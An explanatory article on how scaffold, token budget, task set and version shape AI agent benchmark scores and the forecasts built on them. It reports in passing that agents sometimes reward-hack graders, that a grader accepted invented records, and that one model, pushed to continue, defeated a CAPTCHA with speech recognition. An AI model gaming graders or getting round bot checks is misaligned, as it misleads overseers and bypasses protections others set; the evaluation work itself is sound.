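# Forecasting AI capability from benchmark scores: how scaffold, budget, task set and version limit what a score shows

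## What a benchmark score records and what a forecast asks of it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Developers, outside evaluators and governments use benchmarks to compare models and track progress, and forecasters use them to estimate what later models will be able to do. Early benchmarks for language models mostly consisted of questions with short answers. Many newer ones test agents, which work on a task over many steps, running commands and reading the output, before submitting finished work.

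A benchmark result usually reaches the public as one number beside a model's name, and readers tend to treat that number as a measure of ability in a whole field. For example, they may take a pass rate on a few dozen hacking exercises to mean that "AI can do expert cyber work". This is a domain-wide claim, a statement about a whole field based on scores on some of its tasks. The claim may be true, but the number alone cannot establish it because of how evaluators produce such numbers.

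### How an evaluator runs an agent benchmark

METR, a research non-profit, measures what AI agents can do, mostly in software. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes one of its tasks, which is to write a Python script that converts data files from one format to another, working out the rules from example files. This takes a skilled person 56 minutes.

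To test a model on such a task, the evaluator puts the instructions and files in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and connects the model to it through a scaffold. The scaffold, or harness, is the software that gives the model prompts and tools, manages its memory and controls when it stops. When the scaffold sends the instructions, the model replies with text that can include a tool call, such as a request to open a file or run a command. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the output to the text that the model sees next, and prompts the model for another step. This repeats until the model submits its work or uses up its budget, which is the run's limit on tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), attempts, turns, time or money. A grader then marks the submission, and for code this is usually a program that runs a set of tests. Some tasks yield a score on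 a scale, which Kwa and colleagues convert to a pass or a fail at a threshold that represents human performance. The evaluator runs every task several times and averages the results.

People make decisions before and after the benchmark runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page updated with new measurements, its staff first try a model on a small separate set of tasks, choose a scaffold for it and fix failures unrelated to ability. This effort to bring out a model's best performance is called elicitation. They then launch six runs per task, about 1,000 in all. Afterwards they check whether the token budget was large enough and look for reward hacks, runs in which the agent satisfied the grader without doing the task. Several reviewers decide how to re-score those runs. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI evaluators, lists agent reliability,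 scaffold design and sandbox configuration among the issues that agents add to ordinary benchmark testing.

### The score as a function of five arguments

It helps to write the score as a function:

S(model, scaffold, budget, task set, version)

The task set is the tasks in the benchmark. The version is the exact release of the benchmark, model, grader and test environment. All the choices apart from the model make up the protocol. A published score is the value of S at one point, plus some random variation.

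Changing a single setting can greatly change a model's benchmark score. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran the small open model Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems and varied only the cap on answer length. The score rose from 0.08% with a cap of eight tokens to 93.18% with a cap of 1,024. The lowest score is obviously flawed, because every answer was cut off before it reached a result. The problem is harder to spot at 256 tokens, where the score of 51.55% looks like an ordinary result for a mediocre model, even though 59% of the answers had hit the cap. Verma also took a fixed set of finished answers and changed only the rule for extracting the final number from the text. Depending on the rule, the score ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%.

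Scaffold and version also affect scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, reports that changing only the scaffold shifts scores on a well-known coding benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. METR (2026) notes that when it moved to a larger task suite and new evaluation software in January 2026, its estimate for each model changed somewhat, though generally within the earlier margins of error.

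All this matters most when someone compares two scores. Suppose an old model scored 40% with a budget of one million tokens and a new model scores 60% with ten million (the numbers are invented). The gap of 20 points splits into two parts:

S(new, 10M) − S(old, 1M) = [S(new, 1M) − S(old, 1M)] + [S(new, 10M) − S(new, 1M)]

The first bracket is the effect of the better model, and the second is the effect of the larger budget. The published figures give only the left-hand side. Budget is therefore a confound, meaning something other than the model that differs between two scores and could explain the gap. Separating the two effects requires running the new model on the old budget. If it scores 45%, the model accounts for 5 points and the budget for 15.

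Even that split is not the only correct one. If the old model would have reached 50% with ten million tokens, the change of model accounts for 10 points when both models have that budget. A better model may gain more from extra tokens, in which case the size of the improvement depends on the budget.

### Repeated attempts and pass@k

For a single attempt per task, the score is just the pass rate. When a model gets several attempts, evaluators often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

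pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, applied the measure to Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. They show three of their programming problems, on which a single attempt succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten attempts those chances become almost 100%, 84% and 5%, for an average of 63%. Averaging the three single-attempt rates first, which gives 36%, and putting that into the formula would give 99%. That is far too high, because retries do little for the problem that the model almost never solves. To avoid this error, Chen and colleagues draw n attempts per problem (200 in their case), count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one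 success, which they then average over problems.

It is reasonable to assume that attempts are independent for Codex, where every attempt starts afresh from the same prompt. The assumption can fail for agents, because several attempts may hit the same broken tool or a scaffold may pass notes from one attempt to the next.

### Time horizon

Pass rates on different benchmarks do not share a scale, and a benchmark loses its use once scores come near the maximum. Kwa and colleagues proposed a unit that avoids both problems. They timed skilled people on each task and then asked how a model's success falls off as the human time t grows. The curve they fit is logistic:

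p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

The values of h and β are fitted separately for each model. Written as odds, the formula is p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β. At 50% success the odds are 1, so t = h, and h is the 50% time horizon. At 80% success the odds are 4, so the 80% time horizon is t = h/4^(1/β). The slope β sets the ratio between the two horizons.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in METR's first results in early 2025. The ratio is close to 4, so β is about 1, and the fitted curve implies success on about a third of two-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour ones. These horizons are long out of date. In May 2026, METR warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported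 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks in human working time, and the agent itself usually finishes much faster. The human times come from people new to the task, as a contractor would be. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts per task would leave fewer than 2% of tasks unsolved. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call the usual fit's assumption of independent outcomes "certainly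 wrong", though they add that this doesn't necessarily make the curves wrong. They also find that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

Better results on short tasks can also lower a model's estimated 50% horizon. When METR (2026) changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success, the fitted curve became steeper. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled. The human times are uncertain as well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in them as large as the spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the time the frontier horizon takes to double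 changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis.

### How far luck moves a pass rate

The usual measure of luck in a score is its standard error. For pass/fail tasks, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

where s is the pass rate and n the number of tasks. At 50% success on 12 tasks this is √(0.25/12), or 14.4 percentage points. On 500 tasks it is 2.2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so with 12 tasks it runs from roughly 22% to 78%. That is compatible with a weak model and with a strong one. With 500 tasks it runs from about 46% to 54%.

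Rerunning the same 12 tasks removes only part of the uncertainty in a score. Miller works through a case in which success rates on the tasks are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Repetition can remove at most two thirds of the variance in that case, so with 12 tasks the standard error never drops below 8.3 points. The remaining variance comes from which tasks are in the set. Related tasks increase the standard error further, and on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one, which treats the questions as independent. Two models that attempt the same tasks share much of the variation from task selection, so an analyst can cancel part of it by comparing them task by task.

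The formula treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger population. Whether that is appropriate depends on what the reader wants to know. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact questions in the benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider set of similar questions). Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

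### One number, three questions

People use benchmark scores to answer at least three different questions: how models compare under one fixed protocol, what a model can do when someone elicits its capabilities well, and what performance ordinary users get.

A comparison between models uses the values of S measured with the same scaffold and budget for every model. A statement about what a model can do needs the highest S over all the scaffolds and budgets that someone could reasonably try. The performance users get is an average of S over the products and settings they actually use and the patience they have. One number could serve all three purposes only if scaffold and budget hardly affected S.

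Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, a variant of Codex, on 164 programming problems, and its score depended heavily on how many attempts it had and how one was chosen. With one attempt per problem, it solved 37.7%. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5% when the problem's own tests were used to pick out a correct one, but only 44.5% when the choice was based on the model's own confidence. A programmer who already has good tests can get near 77.5%, while one who accepts the first suggestion in a code editor gets 37.7%.

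Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and leading products such as Claude Code for assessing the frontier. A standard scaffold may suit one model better than another, so the comparison partly measures how well each model fits the scaffold. Tailoring the scaffold to each model avoids this problem, but the evaluator may end up tuning to the test. A forecast of dangerous capabilities mostly needs the score a model reaches with strong elicitation, because a determined attacker will work to get the most out of the model, while a forecast of effects on office work needs something closer to the score ordinary users would get. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* accordingly makes defining objectives part of the first step, along with choosing a benchmark.

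### From a score to a forecast

Suppose an agent passes 60% of a set of security exercises. Turning that score into a forecast takes several steps, and each adds an assumption.

1. In this run, the agent solved 60% of the tasks. Even this assumes a sound grader. Epoch AI found three models that scored 13% to 15% on GPQA Diamond, a science test with four options per question, where guessing gives 25%. They had put their answers in the wrong format.

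2. The model would do about as well under other protocols. This assumes that scaffold and budget matter little. Anthropic reported 65% on the same science test for its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%. Epoch AI blames differences in settings but cannot say which, because those who run benchmarks often leave out the prompt and temperature (a setting for randomness).

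3. It would do about as well on other tasks of the same kind. This assumes that the task set fairly represents a task distribution, the wider population of tasks behind it. METR considers this the largest source of uncertainty in its horizons, often a factor of two in each direction. When it dropped the publicly available tasks, about 15% of its suite, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the change came from a handful of optimisation tasks at which that model excels.

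4. AI can do the work of the domain. This assumes that the tasks an evaluator can package and mark by machine resemble the rest of the field. METR's own tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and agents did worse on messier ones. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) starts from the observation that AI abilities vary greatly between types of task, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

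5. Later models will do better at a predictable rate. This assumes that the past trend continues and that it holds for the domain in question. Epoch AI found a recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both, and both have answers that a computer can check, so the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to mark.

6. The world will change accordingly. This assumes that success on tasks carries over to real workplaces, where much depends on context. In an experiment with METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based 80% horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google for their internal work, and finds the former 33 and 41 times as long.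 That is one commentator's calculation, and its benchmark side is an estimate converted from a general capability index, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. A gap even a tenth as large would still change most forecasts about jobs or research.

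## Find the scaffold behind the score

The first thing to look up about an agent's score is the scaffold, because the same model can fail a task in one scaffold and pass it in another. The scaffold is often hard to find. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) complain in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that evaluators publish a score under the model's name and rarely disclose the scaffold.

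### How a scaffold can turn a failure into a success

The parts to look up are the tools, the prompts, the handling of context, the response to errors and the stopping rule.

A model can fail because a tool is easy to misuse. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran five models in several scaffolds and studied the logs. In the open-source scaffold OpenHands, Kimi K3 often called the file editor without supplying the text to write. OpenHands ends a run after several identical failures, and it cut off 48 Kimi runs for this mistake. In one of those runs, the model had finished its design but had not yet written any code, and the same design passed in two other scaffolds. The parser also matters when a model writes its tool calls as plain text. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a strict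 parser rejects a call with a stray comma, while a lenient one repairs it and lets the run continue.

A scaffold's prompt can give a model a method of working. Zhu and colleagues compare a scaffold whose prompt of about 200 words only fixes the output format with one whose 2,000-word prompt includes worked examples, a planning procedure and a step for revising the plan. A model that would otherwise rush into a long task may succeed with the second. A prompt can also conflict with the benchmark's instructions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark that told agents to return a blank if they could not find the answer, while the scaffold told them to return an answer and set a flag. Some models returned an explanation of why they had no answer, which lowered their scores.

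Context handling matters on long tasks because a model can only take in so much text at once. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding scaffolds. Mini-SWE-agent keeps the whole history and stops when it no longer fits. With Qwen3.8-27B, this limit ended 11 of 45 attempts at hard tasks. Claude Code and OpenCode, which compress older history, lost at most one attempt this way. The benefit was smaller than it looks, because those two scaffolds failed most of the same tasks anyway.

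Whether a run succeeds can depend on how the scaffold responds to errors. On a larger set of tasks, the same model often hit the limit on the length of a single response. Claude Code then prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not, so 34 OpenCode attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed.

Time limits and stopping rules determine whether a model has a chance to recover from an error. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, Kimi K3 had to move text in an image. In two scaffolds, it started the image editor with a command that never finished. One scaffold, PI, has no default time limit on commands, so nothing more happened until the 40-minute deadline. The other, openJiuwen, stopped the command after five minutes and reported a timeout. The model then worked out what had gone wrong, found that the image had already been saved, checked it and passed. Li and colleagues add that the second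 run was partly lucky, and that the first is no evidence that Kimi cannot recover from such an error.

In another task, GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and asked the user to complete it. Two scaffolds ended the run at that point, and it scored zero. A third scaffold, openJiuwen, automatically prompted the model twice to continue. The model then installed speech recognition software, solved the audio version of the CAPTCHA and passed the task. Many companies would prefer a model that stops and asks the user, as it did in the failed runs.

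### From a simple loop to Claude Code

In ReAct, one of the simplest scaffolds, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. METR uses ReAct for many of its time horizon measurements, along with a more elaborate scaffold called Triframe. Before each Triframe action, one subagent (a separate call to the model with its own instructions) gives strategic advice, several others propose actions, and several more compare the proposals. Triframe carries out only the highest-rated proposal. This can catch a bad command before it runs, but each step takes many more model calls than in ReAct.

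Codex and Claude Code are OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a more sophisticated file editor. Claude Code also runs its main agent in a loop, but that agent can start subagents to search code or plan the next steps. Both products have much more elaborate prompts than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep to-do lists on long tasks, and each company has optimised its product for its own models. Many people therefore expect them to beat METR's scaffolds easily.

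### Where the scaffold moved scores a lot

Epoch AI found differences of up to 15 points between scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. On the related SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. Zhang, Xu and colleagues take both figures from a leaderboard run by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. The best and worst of the six leading models were only 4.9 points apart in SEAL, about half the 9.5 points that Claude Opus 4.5 gained from the change of scaffold.

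The gaps are larger still on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Kapoor and colleagues ran models in a generalist scaffold and in scaffolds built for particular benchmarks. Models scored higher in the specialised scaffold in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. On the SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in the specialised scaffold and 34% in the generalist one, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. *The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026) collects 64 published pairs of scores like these, mostly from the same leaderboard, and reports a median gap of 15.6 points. The largest gap was 48 points, for o4-mini, which scored 6% in one scaffold and 54% in the other.

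In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues also used the leaderboard's data to study cost. In the strongest cases, switching from the generalist scaffold to a specialised one cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. They estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the price of a fixed level of performance about tenfold a year, so such a switch is worth roughly two years of that progress. They stress that these results are relative to one generalist scaffold, and that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks.

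Leaderboard data can't show which part of a scaffold raised a score, so Zhang, Xu and colleagues built three scaffolds and ran three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The first scaffold was minimal. The second added compressed context, simpler tool descriptions and retries. The third also checked the work, detected repeated actions and allowed a return to an earlier state. GLM-5.1 scored 13 points higher with the third scaffold than with the first, and GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 each scored 8.5 points higher. According to the logs, the second scaffold mainly reduced malformed outputs and repeated exploration, and the third flagged failed edits and useless tests before the model submitted its work.

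Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that changing the model within a scaffold moved scores by only 2.5 to 5 points, and they argue that scaffolds often matter more than models at the frontier. Their experiment was likely to produce this result because they picked three models that were almost tied on a coding leaderboard, and their minimal scaffold had no retries or context compression. Comparing a strong model with a weak one in two well-made scaffolds could easily give the opposite result.

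### Where it hardly moved them

In February 2026, METR tested whether Claude Code and Codex would raise its measured time horizons. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, then compared the results with its earlier measurements of the same models in ReAct and Triframe, respectively. METR made the comparisons using bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the results with repeats allowed. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe looked somewhat better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

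One possible reason the products did no better, based on the logs, is that programmers mostly use them interactively, while METR's agents work alone. At the end of many runs in Codex, GPT-5 offered further help even though there was no user. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to its to-do list after the plan had turned out badly, and submitted a solution it had identified as poor. METR admits that it adapted both products roughly and that a few changes might have helped moderately. Its horizon estimates also have wide margins of error, so the test rules out a huge advantage for the products but not a modest one.

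In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, presented at ICML 2026, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks. For the same model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and only the largest gap was clearly distinguishable from zero. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each scaffold also had its own typical way of failing, which was the same for both models. OpenCode runs, for example, tended to idle until time ran out.

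Fifty tasks are too few to show that scaffolds hardly matter. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks, a test would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. Their own study uses 445 tasks and, unusually, includes a control, in which they reran the same model in the same scaffold and counted how many tasks switched between pass and fail. On 45 hard tasks, a rerun changed a median of 13% of results, and so did a change of scaffold. A change of model changed 26%.

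On the larger set, two scaffolds running the same model scored within 5 points of each other in eight of twelve comparisons, even allowing for error. Averaged over four models, scores in Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, even though Claude Code sends about 20 times as much text in its opening instructions and tool descriptions, and mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

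There were exceptions. OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, probably in part because of the cut-off responses. It led mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, by 14 points on the hard tasks in two runs but by less than 2 on the larger set.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different scaffolds. The leaderboard's biggest gaps are between a scaffold designed for the benchmark and a generalist one in which the model must write Python code for every action. Liu and Han compared three mature coding scaffolds on coding tasks. A bad scaffold may well lower a model's score by 30 points while all the good ones score within 5 points of each other. A poor connection between scaffold and benchmark can lower the score even more. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full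 one.

The specialised scaffold usually scored higher on the leaderboard, but it also cost more in 20 of the 24 comparisons, so some of its advantage may come from the extra tokens. METR gave both scaffolds the same token budget, and when it repeated the Claude Code run with four times as many tokens, the time horizon barely changed. Spending more does not guarantee a better score. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra solved 60.3% of a set of command-line tasks in PI at $4.66 per task, and 52.4% in another scaffold at $19.94.

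Selecting the best and worst scores widens the published gaps between scaffolds. Donahue took the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring system for each model in the SWE-bench part of his collection. The more systems people have submitted for a model, the further apart those two scores will be, even if all the scaffolds are equally good. In a study that Liu and Han cite, ten runs of one unchanged set-up on SWE-bench Verified were up to 6 points apart. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office work, has a milder form of the same problem. It reports a median gap of 8.6 points between the best and worst of five scaffolds for the same model. If each score had a standard deviation of 3.7 points, luck alone would produce an average gap of that size between the best and worst of five equally good scaffolds.

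A single run can also show a scaffold effect that another run does not. In Liu and Han's first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 tasks, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a statistically significant difference.

### When the ranking of two models flips

Scaffolds also do not add the same number of points to every model. METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Claude Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, and that GPT-5 does better in Triframe. An evaluator who ran both models in the same scaffold would therefore favour the one that does better in it.

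Li and colleagues have complete figures for a newer pair of models. These are the shares of 63 tasks solved on Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of difficult command-line work:

| | OpenHands | PI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 60.3% |
| Leader | Claude, by 7.9 points | GPT, by 30.2 points |

If PI simply made the tasks harder or easier for everyone, the gap between the two models would stay about the same. It changes by 38.1 points instead. This is the interaction of model and scaffold:

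[S(Claude, OpenHands) − S(GPT, OpenHands)] − [S(Claude, PI) − S(GPT, PI)] = 7.9 − (−30.2) = 38.1

Each score comes from one run, so luck could explain some of these differences. If we apply the standard error formula to each score and treat the four as independent, the interaction has a standard error of about 12 points, so it is probably real. Claude's lead in OpenHands amounts to five tasks and has a standard error of about 9 points, so it may be luck. GPT-6 Astra led by 17.5 and 12.7 points in the other two scaffolds that Li and colleagues tried with both models. The firm conclusion is that PI suits GPT-6 Astra much better than it suits Claude Opus 5. One likely reason is that GPT-6 Astra sets its own time limit on more than half of its commands in PI, so the scaffold does not have to supply one.

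On a benchmark of web tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with a scaffold that automates the browser and OpenAI models with one that works from screenshots. Gundlach and colleagues used Kendall's τ to compare how models ranked in two scaffolds on GAIA, a set of research questions. τ is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order and −1 if every pair reverses it, so the share of pairs that keep their order is (1 + τ)/2. They found a τ of 0.17, which means about 58% of pairs kept their order, not much more than the 50% expected by chance. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the ranking mostly stayed the same.

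The best scaffold for a model also depends on the tasks. It varied by benchmark for four of the five models that Li and colleagues tested. Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude Opus 5 on two of the three benchmarks, and Codex was never the best for GPT-6 Astra. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that a model scores highest with its developer's own scaffold.

There is also no fixed number of points to subtract for the scaffold when comparing an old model with a new one. Epoch AI believes that weaker models depend more on the scaffold, and *Harness-Bench* (2026), which tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks, partly supports this. Better models varied less between scaffolds when a run needed only 80% of the credit to count as a success (a correlation of −0.73), but the relationship disappeared when a run needed full credit (+0.16). In Donahue's pairs, the gap even grew slightly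 with the model's general ability, although his way of choosing pairs makes this trend hard to trust.

### When the scaffold does the work

In the extreme case, the model hardly affects the score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines ComtradeBench, where an agent collects trade records from a simulated online service. The service sometimes fails, repeats records and mixes in summary rows that don't belong. The agent has to retry failed requests, fetch every page, remove the duplicates and summary rows, and submit the remaining records.

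Two frontier agents, based on Kimi and Claude, both scored 97.5 out of 100, but a rule-based script with no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold retried the requests, went through the pages, cleaned the data and submitted it, so the model only had to fill in a template. Two unrelated open models, one ten times the size of the other, received the same score on every repetition of a task. The frontier scores alone are therefore weak evidence that AI agents have mastered messy data collection.

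The grader missed the problem because it checked the format of the submission and the agent's own account of its work, but never compared the records with the correct ones. A set of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the true set. To find out which flaw mattered, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues changed the scaffold and the grader, separately and together, on one task with seven models. Correcting the grader alone made no difference, because all seven models submitted identical data under the original scaffold. When the models made the decisions themselves and the correct grader was used, four models scored 1.000, GPT-4o scored 0.400 and two scored zero.

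Scores on the repaired test still need careful interpretation. The weakest models scored zero partly because they could not write out the long list of cleaned records, which is a different failing from making bad decisions about retries. The benchmark is also artificial and covers a narrow subject. But running a simple script in the model's place takes little effort and works for any benchmark. If the script scores close to the best models, the score is weak evidence of what those models can do.

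A scaffold can contain answers to the benchmark's tasks. Kapoor and colleagues discarded their results for one customer service scaffold after finding that its prompt included examples taken from the benchmark.

### One common scaffold or the best one for each model

Zhu and colleagues argue for a common scaffold by comparing it to a wind tunnel. Engineers test two wings at the same air density, temperature and speed rather than on different aircraft, and accept that the tunnel is not a real flight. Zhu and colleagues likewise want evaluators to run every model with the same prompts, memory and tools, and to give the scaffold a version number so that nobody compares scores across versions. They reject Claude Code and Codex as the common scaffold because running a competitor's model in either would partly measure how well that model works in a product designed for someone else's model.

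No scaffold is neutral, even when every model is tested in the same one. OpenHands and PI are independent of Anthropic and OpenAI, yet they give opposite rankings. Training can make this worse. Liu and Han cite evidence that models fine-tuned in one scaffold lose as much as 29 points in another. Some scaffolds are still fairer than others. *When Agents Fail* (2026) measured how close each scaffold came to each model's best observed score. OpenCode came closest overall, and its results were similar for all three models.

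The argument for using the best scaffold for each model is that the score comes closer to what the model can do. Gundlach and colleagues recommend running several scaffolds and taking the highest score when assessing maximum capability. A single fixed scaffold may also become outdated, because a scaffold built around the weaknesses of one generation of models can hold back the next.

However, the highest of several scores is biased upwards, because it tends to come from a lucky run. The bias grows with the number of scaffolds an evaluator tries, and a developer may well try more on its own model than on a competitor's. *Harness-Bench* avoids this bias by choosing the scaffold for each model on one set of tasks and measuring the score on another.

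The choice of scaffold affects trends as well as single comparisons. A series of scores from one fixed scaffold leaves out improvements to scaffolds, while a series of best scores combines progress in models and scaffolds. The best scores are closer to what users and attackers will have, so they are usually the better basis for forecasting capability. To learn how much of the progress comes from the models, an evaluator has to run old and new models in both an old and a new scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a two-by-two grid of this kind as the minimum for separating the effects of model and scaffold, though they also accept comparisons of models in one fixed scaffold if evaluators disclose it. Liu and Han would add a rerun to show how much scores vary between identical runs.

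## Find the budget: tokens, attempts and feedback

Even within one fixed scaffold, a model's score depends on its budget of tokens, time and attempts, and evaluators often don't report that budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 61 sources of published scores, including papers, leaderboards and developers' own reports. No token limit was given in 69% of the sources, no time limit in 77%, and no limit on the number of answers a model could submit in a run in 46%. Some evaluators may have set no limit, but a reader can't tell. The study, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also measures how much the budget changes scores on seven benchmarks.

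### What a token limit counts

The unit of a budget can affect which setup it favours. *AlphaDiana* (2026) compares agents on problems with checkable answers. On a mathematics competition, the model Qwen3.5-27B used 24.6% fewer output tokens in the OpenCode scaffold than when it answered directly, but took 49.6% longer. A token limit would therefore favour OpenCode, and a time limit would favour answering directly.

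A token limit may apply only to output tokens, which the model writes, or to total tokens, which also include what it reads. An agent rereads its whole history at every step, so its total can grow quickly. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes a successful run of 153 requests in which the history grew to 164,000 tokens, with a median of only 2,900 new tokens per request. If the history grew steadily, the run used about 12 million total tokens, though the agent saw well under a million tokens of new text. A limit of ten million total tokens is therefore much more restrictive than a limit of ten million output tokens.

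### Reading a capability curve

A capability curve plots a model's score against its budget. McFadyen and colleagues build theirs from a single set of long runs. For each run i, they record the final score s_i (1 or 0 on most benchmarks) and the number of tokens κ_i at which the run first reached it. The run's own curve is

S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

and the benchmark's curve is the average of S_i(t) over all runs. Suppose a model makes five runs at a task with a cap of ten million tokens, and succeeds after 0.8, 3 and 9 million tokens in three of them. The curve is 20% from 0.8 million, 40% from 3 million and 60% from 9 million. An evaluator with a cap of five million would have reported 40%.

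The horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, so a straight line means every tenfold increase in tokens adds the same number of points. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, success rates roughly followed such a line. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 18 points per tenfold increase. On the same line, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

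To judge whether a curve is still rising where the evaluation stopped, McFadyen and colleagues calculate its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

Here y is the score in percent. Dividing by log₁₀(2), which is 0.301, converts the gain from one doubling into a gain per tenfold increase. If a model scores 59% at five million tokens and 62% at the cap of ten million, g is 3/0.301, or about 10 points per tenfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues say a curve has weak remaining growth when g is below 1, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

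That threshold is very low for the number of runs. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, each curve rests on 12 tasks with five runs each. One extra success among those 60 runs adds 1.7 points, so a single success in the last doubling gives a slope of 5.5 and the curve counts as still rising. On SWE-bench Pro, with 500 runs per curve, two late successes are enough. McFadyen and colleagues found no clear pattern in which models were still improving on SWE-bench Pro, which may be due to luck.

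### Plateau or cut-off?

If a run hits its cap without success, we know only that the attempt needed more than the cap, if it would ever have succeeded. A benchmark score counts that run as a failure. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) instead treats the number of steps to success as unknown but above the cap, as a medical trial treats the survival time of patients who are still alive when it ends.

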